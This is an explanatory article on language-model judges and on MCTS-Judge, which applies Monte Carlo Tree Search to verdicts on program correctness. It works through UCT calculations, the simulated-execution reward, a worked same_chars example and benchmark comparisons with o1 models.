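# Monte Carlo Tree Search for More Reliable Language-Model Judges

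## Language-model judges and Monte Carlo Tree Search: the background

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads the output of another system, usually also a language model, and returns a verdict, such as whether a program is correct, how many points out of 100 an essay earns, or which of two answers is better. Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) is an older procedure that comes from programs that play board games. It grows a tree of options by repeated trials and spends more trials on the branches that have scored well. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds this search to a judge of program code, so that the judge works through many alternative sequences of narrow checks before it gives a verdict. Other researchers run the search beforehand to produce scoring rules, training data or test cases. In both cases, researchers hope that extra computation will make judges more reliable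 on tasks where one quick reading often goes wrong.

People use LLM judges mainly because the alternatives take so much time, money or effort. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, chiefly because it requires time, money and specialised knowledge. Unit tests, which feed a program an input and compare its output with the right one, are more objective, but somebody has to write them and set up an environment to run the code. Metrics that compare a program's text with a known correct program are easy to use but work badly, since two programs can do the same thing with very different code. By August 2025 He and colleagues had found 42 studies that used LLM judges in software engineering, 27 of them on generated code. Judges can also do well on general chat, where early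 work found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026).

### What a judge returns

He and colleagues define a judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item or items to evaluate and, optionally, a reference solution (a known correct answer for comparison). It returns a result, or verdict, sometimes with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The verdict usually comes in one of three forms.

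The simplest verdict is correct or incorrect. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the model receives a question q, a reference answer r and a candidate answer c, and returns a verdict v. The reference can be missing, as in one prompt from *VerifyBench* (2025) that contains only a mathematics problem and a proposed solution. The model must analyze the solution and end with a line that reads yes or no.

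A score rates a single output on a scale, often using a rubric that describes what each range means. Teachers' marks are one example. Another is *RealMath-Eval* (2026), in which judges mark individual student solutions against a reference answer, with partial credit.

A pairwise verdict states which of two answers is better. A typical prompt, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), instructs the model to answer A or B, or C for a tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The instruction about order is meant to counter position bias, the known tendency of judges to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

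These forms carry different information. The winner of a pair may still be wrong, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that forced choices can overstate the evidence that two answers differ in quality. A verdict of correct or incorrect suits a program that either meets its specification or does not, and MCTS-Judge returns this kind of verdict.

### Why code and mathematics are hard to judge

A reader can reach some verdicts just by reading the text, such as whether a reply is polite, in French, or under 200 words. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) separates these from verdicts that a judge must derive, and gives the correctness of a mathematics solution as an example of the second kind.

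Program code shows why derivation is laborious. Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, but the code sorts the list and returns the next-to-last element. On the list 3, 1, 2 it correctly returns 2, but on 5, 5, 1 it returns 5 instead of 1. The mistake is not apparent from the code's wording. To find it, a judge has to think of an input with a repeated number, work out what the function should return, trace what it actually returns, and compare the two. That is a good part of the work of writing the function correctly. One failing input is enough to prove the program wrong, but a judge that finds none has not proved it right, however many inputs it traces.

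According to *JURIST* (2026), an assessment of code has to cover its behaviour on edge cases, the soundness of its algorithm, and its time and memory use. Assessing mathematics requires checking the logic that connects each line to the next, because a solution can reach the right number by an invalid step or skip the one step that needed an argument.

If judging an answer means partly redoing the work, a model's ability to judge should depend on its ability to solve the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) supports this. It had models answer a question themselves and then use their own answer as the reference when judging someone else's. Models are generally better at confirming right answers than at catching wrong ones, and this method made them substantially better at catching wrong ones, provided they knew the right answer. When a model was confidently wrong, it used its own mistake as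 the reference and marked down answers that may have been correct. Extra work can therefore make a judge less reliable as well as more reliable, depending on the answer it reaches.

### Accuracy and consistency

A judge's accuracy is easy to confuse with its consistency. A judge is accurate if its verdicts agree with the result of running the program, with the known answer or, where no such fact exists, with careful human ratings. It is consistent if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. A good judge needs both, but consistency is far easier to measure because that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

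A judge can also be very consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first answer, which would be perfectly consistent across repeated runs and as biased as possible. The paper also reports milder cases in real models, which showed severe position bias even though their agreement across repeated runs was above 0.95 (1 is perfect).

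*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) measures this gap in a small experiment with 100 questions, 20 each on facts, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. GPT-2, a small, old language model with 124 million parameters, wrote three answers to each question. Nine people rated all 300 answers from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two models that run on a local computer, then scored every answer three times with a fixed rubric.

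Choosing between LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by repeatability would have meant picking the worse judge of mathematics. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the 300 answers, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. But on the 60 mathematics answers, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.026 with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none, and differed from that rating by 36 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the same answers had a correlation of 0.506 and an average difference of about 17 points.

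The study shows that a judge can repeat its own scores almost perfectly and still have almost no agreement with people. The 0.026 correlation should not be used to estimate how well a leading model judges mathematics, because the sample was only 60 answers to 20 questions and both judges are tiny by the standards of late 2026. Noise in the human ratings does not explain the low correlation, since any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average. A GPT-2 of that size can barely do arithmetic, so most of its mathematics answers were probably bad, and if the human ratings bunched near the bottom of the scale, that alone would lower the correlation. But bunching cannot fully explain the result, because Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.506 on the same answers, and bunching does not produce a 36-point miss.

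Tiwari also found that across all 300 answers, the two judges correlated with each other at 0.531, but with the human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340. The judges apparently share some of their errors, which limits what pooling their verdicts could achieve.

### Spending more computation on a verdict

Test-time compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Training adjusts the model's parameters once, for all the problems it will later be given. At test time the parameters stay fixed, and the extra computation goes into a single problem, through a longer derivation, more attempts, or a search through alternatives.

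Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 models, from 2024, are the standard early example. This approach is attractive for judges because tracing a program by hand takes many steps, and a judge that must answer at once can't write them out.

In majority voting, the same judge returns several verdicts on the same item, with some randomness in how it generates its text, and the most frequent verdict stands. (Researchers also call this method self-consistency, which is confusing because Tiwari and others use that term for repeatability.) *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how many votes it takes to get a stable result. It gave judges the same pairs of answers repeatedly and treated the majority of 50 trials as the judge's settled verdict. On average, a majority vote needed 11 trials to match that verdict with 95% probability.

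Taking 11 votes strengthens whichever verdict the judge already leans toward on an item, and that verdict may be wrong. Suppose a judge is right about a certain program 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of three votes is then right 64.8% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Voting makes little difference with a judge like LLaMA-3-8B, which nearly always repeats the same answer.

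Each vote is also produced independently of the others. The eleventh attempt starts from scratch, even if one line of checking proved useful in the first ten and another proved a waste. MCTS uses the results of earlier attempts to decide which line to pursue next.

### How Monte Carlo Tree Search works

Monte Carlo Tree Search came out of the board game Go, where programmers could not write a good formula for how strong a position is. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fairly good estimate. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012) write in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* that the best such formulas for Go judged positions at a beginner's level, and that a player has some 200 moves to choose from in each of about 300 turns. A program can instead play many quick, partly random games from the position to the end and average the results. "Monte Carlo" is the general name for estimates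 by random sampling. But a program that samples every move equally often wastes most of its games on bad moves.

MCTS keeps a tree in memory. The root represents the current situation, each branch is an option, and every node below the root stores how many times the search has passed through it and the total reward from those passes. One complete pass from the root to the end is called a rollout, though writers on Go often use that word for the third of the four phases below. Each rollout goes as follows.

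1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program picks a branch by a fixed rule, moves to the node it leads to, picks again, and goes on until it reaches a node with an option it has not yet tried.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new node to the tree for one such option.
3. **Simulation.** From the new node it continues to the end by some cheap method, in Go by playing semi-random moves, and there it receives a reward, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
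4. **Backpropagation.** It goes back up the path it took. At every node on the path it raises the visit count by one and adds the reward to the total.

The next rollout then begins with slightly better estimates. When time runs out, the program plays the root option with the best average or the most visits. The resulting tree is deep under the promising options and shallow elsewhere.

Everything hangs on the rule in the selection phase. Always taking the branch with the best average so far is a mistake, because a good branch that was unlucky on its first try would never get another. Trying all branches equally is the waste that the tree was meant to prevent. The usual compromise is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For each branch the program computes

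UCT = Q/N + c · √(ln N_parent / N)

and follows the branch with the highest value. Q is the total reward from all rollouts that went through the branch, and N is the number of those rollouts, so Q/N is the branch's average reward. N_parent is the number of rollouts that reached the node where the choice takes place, and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant c, which the programmer sets, fixes how much curiosity counts against past success. The square root is a bonus for neglected branches: it shrinks as the branch collects visits of its own and grows, slowly, while the visits go elsewhere. For an untried branch N is zero and the formula breaks down, so programs normally try every branch once before they apply it.

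In this example, six rollouts have reached a node. Four took branch A, for a total reward of 3, and two took branch B, for a total reward of 1.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward Q | 3 | 1 |
| Visits N | 4 | 2 |
| Average reward Q/N | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| √(ln 6 / N) | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| UCT with c = 1 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| UCT with c = 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.97 |

With c = 1, the seventh rollout goes down B by a narrow margin, although A has the better record. It would go down A if c were below about 0.9, for example 0.5. If c = 1 and the rollout through B earns nothing, B's record falls to 1 in 3 and its UCT value to 1.14, while A's value rises slightly to 1.45, so the search returns to A. If the rollout earns a reward of 1 instead, B's value is 1.47 and B gets the eighth rollout as well. At this stage, a single reward, right or wrong, determines which branch the search explores next.

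The rule comes from a classic problem about a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds, who must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári treated the choice at every node of the tree as an instance of this problem. They proved that, for problems of limited length, the probability of choosing a wrong option at the root goes to zero as the number of rollouts grows. However, Gelly and colleagues warn that convergence may take a very long time, and that the method works best when the average reward under a branch is a fair guide to the best result under it. The proof also takes the rewards as given, so "wrong" means wrong as measured by those rewards.

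### From Go to language models

*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) described the tree of random games in the same year that Kocsis and Szepesvári published UCT. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, used a different selection rule, which gave each move a share of the trials according to its probability of being better than the current favourite. It won a computer Go tournament on the small 9×9 board, though Coulom attributed the win largely to luck. Its longer matches against GNU Go, an established program, are more informative. Crazy Stone won 25% of its games with four minutes of thinking time per game, 32% with eight and 36% with sixteen. The margins of error are nearly five points either way, so only the four-minute and sixteen-minute results clearly differ, but this is an early case of a program getting better results from more computation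 at the time of use.

Before MCTS, the strongest Go programs ranked as middling amateurs. Within a few years of its introduction, the program Zen ranked in the top 5% of ranked human players on a large Go server. In 2016 AlphaGo, which combined MCTS with neural networks that proposed moves and evaluated positions, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

Researchers then applied the method to language models. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three changes in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. The search has no opponent's replies to allow for, so it looks for one good sequence of steps. The language model proposes the options, such as the next step of a derivation. A task-specific measure of success replaces the win or loss.

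That last substitution strongly affects how much search helps. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey from largely the same group, reports gains of 10–40% over a single direct answer in mathematics and programming, where a numeric check or unit tests can confirm the final result. The gains are marginal in open-ended writing, where no such confirmation is possible. If the reward is only weakly related to correctness, more search can make results worse, because it becomes more likely to find and select answers whose rewards are wrongly high.

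### A reward without a referee

In Go, the rules determine the reward. The game ends when both players pass, and the winner is found by counting the score. Crazy Stone uses the score of a simulated game as its value. The moves in that game may be poor, but the program never records a loss as a win.

When unit tests exist, they can provide a good, though imperfect, reward for a language model that writes code, because running them shows whether the program passes. A judge's rollout ends in a verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and a proper reward would depend on whether that verdict is true. Any easy and reliable way to check this, such as trustworthy tests, would make the judge unnecessary.

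So the reward has to come from somewhere else. Substitutes used in language-model search include a majority vote among several attempts, a separate model trained to score answers, and a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not only its end. Some systems ask an LLM judge, which is little help when the judge itself needs improving. Wang and colleagues, who name the lack of true labels as the central difficulty, build their reward for MCTS-Judge from simulated execution, in which a language model works through the code line by line, without running it, to predict its output. That prediction can be wrong too, and the convergence proof does not protect against such errors. With enough rollouts, the search will settle on the checks that score highest under the constructed reward, even when that reward is higher for the wrong verdict.

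## How MCTS-Judge searches for a verdict on code

MCTS-Judge asks the base model, the language model that judges the code, a series of narrow questions about a program. It tries eight such series and takes its final verdict from one of them. Wang and colleagues released the system in February 2025 and later revised the paper. The revised version gives the settings and the main prompts, so a reader can work out by hand how the search behaves on a small program.

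MCTS-Judge closely follows the design of an earlier system, presented in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which used MCTS to help small models with mathematics and commonsense questions. Both systems choose branches with UCT, give one reward at the end of a rollout, and add it to every node along the path. They differ in that a branch in the earlier system is a step towards an answer, such as posing a sub-question or rephrasing the problem, while a branch in MCTS-Judge is a check on existing code.

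### Checks, and the option to skip them

Each check, or subtask, concerns one aspect of the program and takes two calls to the base model. Wang and colleagues print the prompt for only one subtask, which assesses the code's logic. In the first call, the model receives the problem statement, an example, the code and, if one exists, a reference solution. It must identify the required functions and analyse whether the code covers them all, without writing a corrected version. In the second call, a separate prompt gives the model this analysis without the code, and the model reduces it to yes or no.

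At each node, the search either runs a subtask it has not yet used on that path or takes the null action, which means running no check at that level. A path through the tree is a sequence of these choices, and its verdict comes from a vote among its checks. Skipping a check can therefore change the verdict.

In the paper's notation, each step's output depends on the problem, the code and the outputs of all earlier steps, so a check of unusual inputs could build on an earlier finding about the logic. But the subtask prompt printed in the paper has no slot for earlier findings. If the other subtask prompts are built the same way, a check gives the same answer anywhere in the tree, apart from random variation in the model's text, and the choice of path only determines which votes are counted.

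### One rollout, step by step

A rollout goes through the four phases of ordinary MCTS, with a verdict and a reward at the end.

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves down through nodes where it has already tried both options. At each one, UCT picks the option with the higher value, and the base model separately says whether the proposed check would make the evaluation more complete. A weighted random draw decides between the two recommendations, with a weight of 0.9 for UCT and 0.1 for the model's self-assessment.
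2. **Expansion.** At the first node with an untried option, the search picks such an option at random, carries it out and adds a new node for it.
3. **Simulation.** The search then runs a further check at every level, never the null action, until it reaches the maximum depth of nine. The resulting sequence of steps is a trajectory.
4. **Verdict and backpropagation.** The trajectory's verdict is the majority vote of its yes-or-no results, combined with a global evaluation of the code. If this verdict agrees with the result of simulated execution, the trajectory earns 1.1, and otherwise nothing. The search then updates the nodes on the path as usual.

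Wang and colleagues do not say how they combine the vote with the global evaluation. The global evaluation may break ties, which can occur when the number of checks is even, but this is a guess.

After eight rollouts, MCTS-Judge draws one trajectory at random, favoring those with higher cumulative reward, and returns its verdict as the final one. Two identical search trees can therefore produce different verdicts. In Go, by contrast, the program plays the option with the best record. Qi and colleagues found no single measure that reliably identified a trajectory with the right answer. They had another small model complete part of each trajectory, kept the trajectories on which the two models agreed, and chose the one with the highest score.

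| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Maximum depth of the tree | 9 |
| Rollouts | 8 |
| Exploration constant in UCT | 3 |
| Weight of UCT | 0.9 |
| Weight of self-assessment | 0.1 |
| Validations of each test case | 5 |
| Test cases simulated | 3 |
| Simulations of each test case | 7 |
| Reward for agreement | 1.1 |
| Temperature (randomness of the model's text) | 0.4 |

The self-assessment has limited influence on the search. Its prompt lists the checks already used but not their results. It also tells the model to skip a check only if running it would seriously harm the evaluation, so the model's answer will presumably be yes nearly every time. A yes can change the outcome only when UCT favours the null action, and the search then follows it one time in ten.

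### How simulated execution produces the reward

Before the search starts, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the problem statement and writes test cases, each with an input and the output that a correct program should return. The prompt instructs it to write five varied cases and to avoid very large computations, as well as extreme edge cases unless the problem requires them. Simple tests suit a small model that must later trace the code without running it, but they are also the most likely to miss a fault that appears only on unusual inputs.

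GPT-4o then checks each test case against the problem statement five times, and the system keeps only the cases that pass consistently. This should remove many careless errors. It is less likely to remove tests based on a misunderstanding of the problem, because the model that misread the statement when writing a test may repeat the mistake in all five checks.

When a rollout reaches the maximum depth, the system picks three stored tests at random and hides their expected outputs. For each test, the base model traces the program as a code interpreter would, tracking the variables, and states the output. The model then compares this output with the expected one under a separate prompt, ignoring differences in format. It repeats the simulation seven times per test, and a majority vote determines whether the test passes. The code counts as correct only if all three tests pass.

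Wang and colleagues chose this method partly because a model's rating of its own reasoning makes a poor reward. They cite Qi and colleagues, who found that small models rated their own reasoning steps almost at random. Tracing a program is a more definite task, and the model can check its result against an expected output that comes from outside its own reasoning. Those outputs also reflect GPT-4o's understanding of the problem, so a small base model doesn't rely only on its own.

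Tracing is still error-prone. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models often fail to simulate a program's behaviour faithfully. In its experiments, training models to predict outputs and using the predictions to choose among candidate programs improved correctness by up to 5.5%. In a typical failure described in *DuET* (2026), a model working through pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, takes an intermediate step that looks plausible but departs from the intended logic. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* reports that judges struggle on harder problems whether they generate unit tests or predict correctness directly, and MCTS-Judge relies on both methods.

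The seven repetitions help more when the model's errors vary from run to run. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model built to simulate execution, which predicted the outputs of short Python programs with 85% accuracy. The base models in MCTS-Judge may do better or worse, but the figure can serve as an illustration. If every simulation were right 85% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of seven would be right 98.8% of the time, and a correct program would pass all three tests about 96% of the time. If the model instead made the same mistake in all seven runs of a test, the repetitions would not help, and a correct program would pass all three tests only 61% of the time.

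A model seems likely to repeat its mistakes on at least some programs. *Debugging code world models* found that 73% of the wrong predictions on those short programs were on text outputs, although only 46% of all outputs were text. A model that has trouble with a particular kind of text operation will probably have it again on the next attempt. Because the rule requires all tests to pass, one wrongly traced test is enough to reject correct code.

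BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 practical Python tasks, includes jobs such as drawing and compressing, for which Wang and colleagues found no meaningful input-output pairs. There they replaced simulated execution with what they call simulated discussions, and gave a reward only when all reasoning steps yielded "positive signals", a term they don't define. If it means that every check must come out as yes, then only trajectories that judge the code correct can earn a reward. On a faulty program, the search would then favour trajectories that skipped the critical checks or got them wrong.

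### Same letters, or the same set of letters

The paper's example is a function called `same_chars`. The problem statement is "Check if two words have the same characters." The code sorts the letters of both words and compares the sorted lists. This works as a test for anagrams, but the task is to check whether the two words contain the same letters, regardless of how often each occurs, so the right verdict is "incorrect". DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B-Instruct, the base model in this example, got it wrong when asked directly, describing the code as an efficient anagram check.

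With MCTS-Judge on top, the same model ran eight checks. Five ended in "false" and three in "true", so the vote went against the code, and the final verdict was right. (The depth setting is nine. One null action would explain the missing check, as would counting the root as a level.)

The written analyses were more critical than this vote suggests. In all eight, the model noted that sorting also compares how often each letter occurs. One of the three "true" votes came after the model wrote that the code "falls short" of the stated requirement, and another came after it wrote that sorting was not valid for this purpose. Before the third, it wrote only that the code might not fit. At least two votes therefore appear to have gone wrong when the model reduced its analysis to a single word.

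The example also involves some luck or outside help. The printed problem statement is ambiguous, and a reader could fairly take it to mean anagrams. Yet one of the analyses quotes a sentence about unique characters as the formal requirement, and that sentence is not in the printed statement. The subtask prompt has room for an example and a reference solution, either of which could have settled the meaning.

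Wang and colleagues do not print the test cases for this function, so the three below are invented to show how the published trajectory could have received its reward.

| Invented input | Right answer | What the code returns | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "abc", "cab" | true | true | pass |
| "abc", "abd" | false | false | pass |
| "aab", "ab" | true | false | fail |

In the last test, both words use only the letters a and b, so a correct program returns true. The code sorts "aab" into a, a, b and "ab" into a, b, finds that the lists differ, and returns false. If the base model traces this correctly in at least four of its seven attempts, the code fails the test and simulated execution labels it incorrect. The trajectory with the five-to-three vote has the same verdict, so it receives a reward of 1.1, as does every node on its path.

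Suppose another rollout skipped three of the five checks that voted against the code, and the remaining five checks gave the same answers as before. The vote would be three to two in favour. Unless the global evaluation changed the outcome, that trajectory would end with a verdict of correct and receive no reward.

The reward would be reversed if the sample missed the revealing test. Suppose five tests remained after GPT-4o's validation, and only one contained a repeated letter that exposed the fault. A random choice of three would include that test 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the code would pass all three tests even if the execution were traced flawlessly, so simulated execution would label it correct and the trajectory that had found the fault would receive no reward.

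### How much the search can learn in eight rollouts

MCTS-Judge sets the exploration constant, which scales UCT's bonus for less-visited branches, to 3. That is high by the standards of game programs. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives the setting with which Kocsis and Szepesvári showed convergence for rewards between 0 and 1, which is equivalent to 2 in MCTS-Judge's version of the formula. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) gives the theoretical value as √2, about 1.41, and reports that smaller values work better in practice. A maximum reward of 1.1 would justify raising these figures by a tenth.

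*Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning* (2024) found that the exploration constant in an earlier language-model search was too small for Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles. It also noted that the best value depends on the scale of the rewards and may need tuning for new data. Go programs use constants smaller than 3, but that alone doesn't make 3 wrong for MCTS-Judge. Its effect depends on how large the exploration bonus is relative to the rewards over so few rollouts.

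Suppose a node has two branches, A and B, and the search has visited A more often. The table shows how much higher A's average reward must be than B's for UCT to choose A again.

| Visits to A | Visits to B | Lead that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.09 |

A's lead over B in average reward can be at most 1.1, when A has always earned the reward and B never has. After three visits to A and one to B, even that lead is too small for A to get the next rollout. After four visits to A and two to B, the next rollout would go to B if A had earned three rewards out of four and B none, since A's lead would be 0.825 and it needs about 0.832. In all these cases the bonus is between 1.9 and 3.5, while the average reward cannot exceed 1.1.

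The bonus therefore determines most of the choices, though rewards can still affect them. If A's average stayed at 0.825 and B's at 0.275, MCTS-Judge's setting would split eight rollouts five to three, while a constant of 1 would split them six to two. If A always earned the reward and B never did, the splits would be six to two and seven to one.

UCT also makes few choices. If the tree grows by the usual rule of one new node per rollout, the first two rollouts only try the two options at the root. If the later rollouts split evenly, UCT chooses six times at the root and twice on the level below. The eight trajectories contain 72 steps in total, so the other 64 come from random expansion or from the rule that simulation always runs another check. Even if the self-assessment disagreed with UCT at all eight choices, it would change fewer than one of them per program on average.

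This also limits how different the trajectories can be. The search can choose the null action only during selection or expansion, near the top of the tree. With an even split, no trajectory can skip more than three of its nine steps, and most skip fewer. The search therefore runs much the same checklist eight times, with a few omissions and some random variation in the answers. Eight rollouts give it little chance to learn which combinations of checks earn the highest reward, as a system with hundreds of rollouts could.

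### What the search is rewarded for

The reward depends only on whether the trajectory's verdict matches the one from simulated execution, so the quality of the analysis doesn't affect it. A trajectory that rejects `same_chars` because sorting is slow gets the same reward as one that rejects it because of repeated letters. A branch's average reward is 1.1 times the share of its rollouts that agreed with simulated execution. If the simulated tests pass but one check repeatedly returns "no", the search can get a higher reward by skipping that check.

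The published procedure also implies that the search tends to carry the result of simulated execution into the final answer, although Wang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The strength of this tendency depends on two details that the paper leaves unclear.

In the final draw, a trajectory's weight is the sum of r(s) over its nodes, but the paper does not define r(s). Suppose the sampled tests miss the fault in `same_chars`, so simulated execution returns "correct" throughout the search. Suppose also that six of the eight trajectories end in the right verdict, "incorrect", and two end in "correct". If r(s) counts only the reward that a trajectory itself earned, the six have a weight of zero, and the final verdict is certain to be "correct".

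If r(s) is the total stored at each node, a trajectory also gets credit for rewards that other trajectories earned at nodes they share. Suppose four rollouts go through each of the two options at the root, one in each group earns the reward, and the paths share nothing further down. Leaving out the root, a trajectory that earned the reward has nine nodes that each store 1.1, for a total of 9.9. A trajectory that earned nothing still has 1.1 from the node it shares. The final verdict is then "correct" with a probability of 75%. More sharing further down would usually increase the relative weight of the six trajectories that earned nothing.

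The same mechanism can correct a judge's verdict when most of its checks miss a fault. In the reverse case, where six trajectories wrongly approve the code, two reject it, and the simulated tests expose the error, the two rejecting trajectories carry most or all of the weight, and the final verdict is probably right. Whether the search helps depends largely on whether simulated execution or the vote among the checks is more accurate for the program being judged.

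Wang and colleagues also leave unclear whether each rollout draws new tests. They say the search selects tests at random when it reaches its maximum depth. This happens once per rollout, which suggests that the tests change each time. But their notation for the result, h(x), depends only on the problem and the code, which would also fit a single result for the whole search.

Drawing a new sample of tests for each rollout would make the reward noisier but the final verdict less dependent on one unlucky sample. Suppose again that one of five tests exposes the fault, and also that the model traces every test correctly, six of eight trajectories end in the verdict "incorrect", and only a trajectory's own reward counts. With a single sample for the whole search, the final verdict is right 60% of the time, which is how often the sample contains the revealing test. With a new sample for each rollout,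 it is right about 82% of the time, because the six trajectories that end in "incorrect" have more chances to earn a reward than the other two.

Unanimous checks can still override simulated execution. If all eight trajectories result in "incorrect", no draw among them can return "correct", whatever the tests showed. This may happen often because the trajectories overlap so much.

One result in the paper suggests that the checks contribute more than this analysis implies. On 100 competition-level tasks from APPS, a collection of Python problems, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time when it relied on test cases alone, while MCTS-Judge reached 80% with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B-Instruct. A judge that mostly repeated the result of simulated execution could not reach 80% if that simulation were no more accurate than the GPT-4o baseline. So either the sevenfold line-by-line simulation is much more accurate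 than the baseline, or the checks often correct it. Comparing the final verdicts with the base model's simulated results, program by program, would show how often the checks change the result and whether they correct it.

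## Direct experiments: does the search make verdicts more accurate?

Wang and colleagues tested MCTS-Judge with five base models on three code benchmarks. In all 15 combinations, it was more accurate than the same model asked directly, by an average of 14.34 percentage points. The largest gain, highlighted in the abstract, was on 100 competition tasks from APPS, where DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 41% to 80%. Gains this large and consistent are not due to chance, but it's harder to tell how much comes from the tree search, because MCTS-Judge also adds written analysis, test cases from GPT-4o and a lot of repetition.

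### The benchmarks and the rival judges

Most of the setup comes from *CodeJudge* (Tong and Zhang, 2024), which had language models judge programs written by other models and compared the verdicts with unit test results. Wang and colleagues used the same three benchmarks: APPS, BigCodeBench and HumanEval-X. They drew the 100 APPS tasks at random. HumanEval-X has 164 introductory tasks in Python, Java, C++, JavaScript and Go, but the percentages for it are consistent with 132 programs per language. Wang and colleagues probably left out the 32 tasks that Tong and Zhang had set aside to tune their scoring.

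The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model from late 2026 judges code. The comparisons between methods are more useful, because each base model also judged with three simpler prompts.

The simplest prompt, the direct baseline, shows the model the problem, an example, the reference solution and the code, and demands a yes or no only. (In the paper's `same_chars` example the direct judge explains itself briefly first, so the models may not always have obeyed.)

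ICE-Score prompts a model to rate functional correctness from 0 to 4. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) classes it as a "Direct Assess" strategy, because the model gives the score without any further procedure. Wang and colleagues count only a 4 as a verdict of correct, as Tong and Zhang had done. This threshold is harsh enough to reject some correct programs. In one of Tong and Zhang's examples, ICE-Score gave a 3 to a correct program that solved the task differently from the reference.

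CodeJudge calls the model twice. In the first call, the model identifies what the task requires, goes through the code's logic and reports any requirements the code doesn't meet. In the second, it reads this report and answers yes or no. Each check in MCTS-Judge also uses two calls in this way. Wang and colleagues print the prompt for only one check, and it describes nearly the same analysis as CodeJudge's. CodeJudge is therefore close to MCTS-Judge with a single check, no tree and no tests, which makes it the most informative of the three baselines.

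### Accuracy with and without the search

The table gives accuracy in per cent when the prompt includes a reference solution. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the direct answer and the second is for MCTS-Judge. The last three rows show reasoning models without the search.

| Model | APPS | HumanEval-X (average) | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 41 → 80 | 65.76 → 79.85 | 51.75 → 62.46 |
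| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 62 → 79 | 66.66 → 85.15 | 63.33 → 71.23 |
| Codestral-22B | 62 → 72 | 70.15 → 78.01 | 42.81 → 68.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 → 62 | 65.30 → 74.70 | 43.16 → 71.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 → 76 | 85.15 → 87.43 | 72.37 → 79.12 |
| o1-preview | 75 | 85.76 | 82.02 |
| o1-mini | 78 | 92.42 | 75.70 |
| QwQ-32B | 60 | 73.03 | 50.96 |

The median of the 15 gains is 10.7 points, so the jump from 41% to 80% is much larger than typical. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest base model, gained least. Its average gain over the three benchmarks was 6.7 points, compared with 14 to 21 for the others, and its accuracy on HumanEval-X rose only from 85.15% to 87.43%, or 15 more correct verdicts out of 660. This is partly because a strong judge has fewer errors to correct, but MCTS-Judge also removed a smaller share of GPT-4o-mini's errors, about a quarter compared with a third to 45% for the other models.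 Five models are too few to establish a trend, but these results are a reason not to expect a 14-point gain from a much stronger model.

On APPS, the abstract's claim that MCTS-Judge surpasses the o1 series holds for two of the five versions. DeepSeek scored 80% and Qwen 79%, against 78% for o1-mini and 75% for o1-preview. The o1 models mostly stayed ahead on the other benchmarks. o1-mini had the best score in every language of HumanEval-X and averaged five points more than the best MCTS-Judge version. o1-preview led on BigCodeBench, but GPT-4o-mini with the search beat o1-mini there and beat o1-preview on HumanEval-X.

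The APPS lead over the o1 models is too small to show that DeepSeek with the search is the better judge. On 100 programs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Comparing two judges on the same programs can be more precise, but even if DeepSeek with the search was right about every program that o1-preview got right, and about five more, the difference could easily be chance. When two equally good judges disagree on five programs, one of them will be right about all five one time in 16. The lead over o1-mini is only two programs. The rise from 41% to 80% is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because at least 39 verdicts must have changed from wrong to right.

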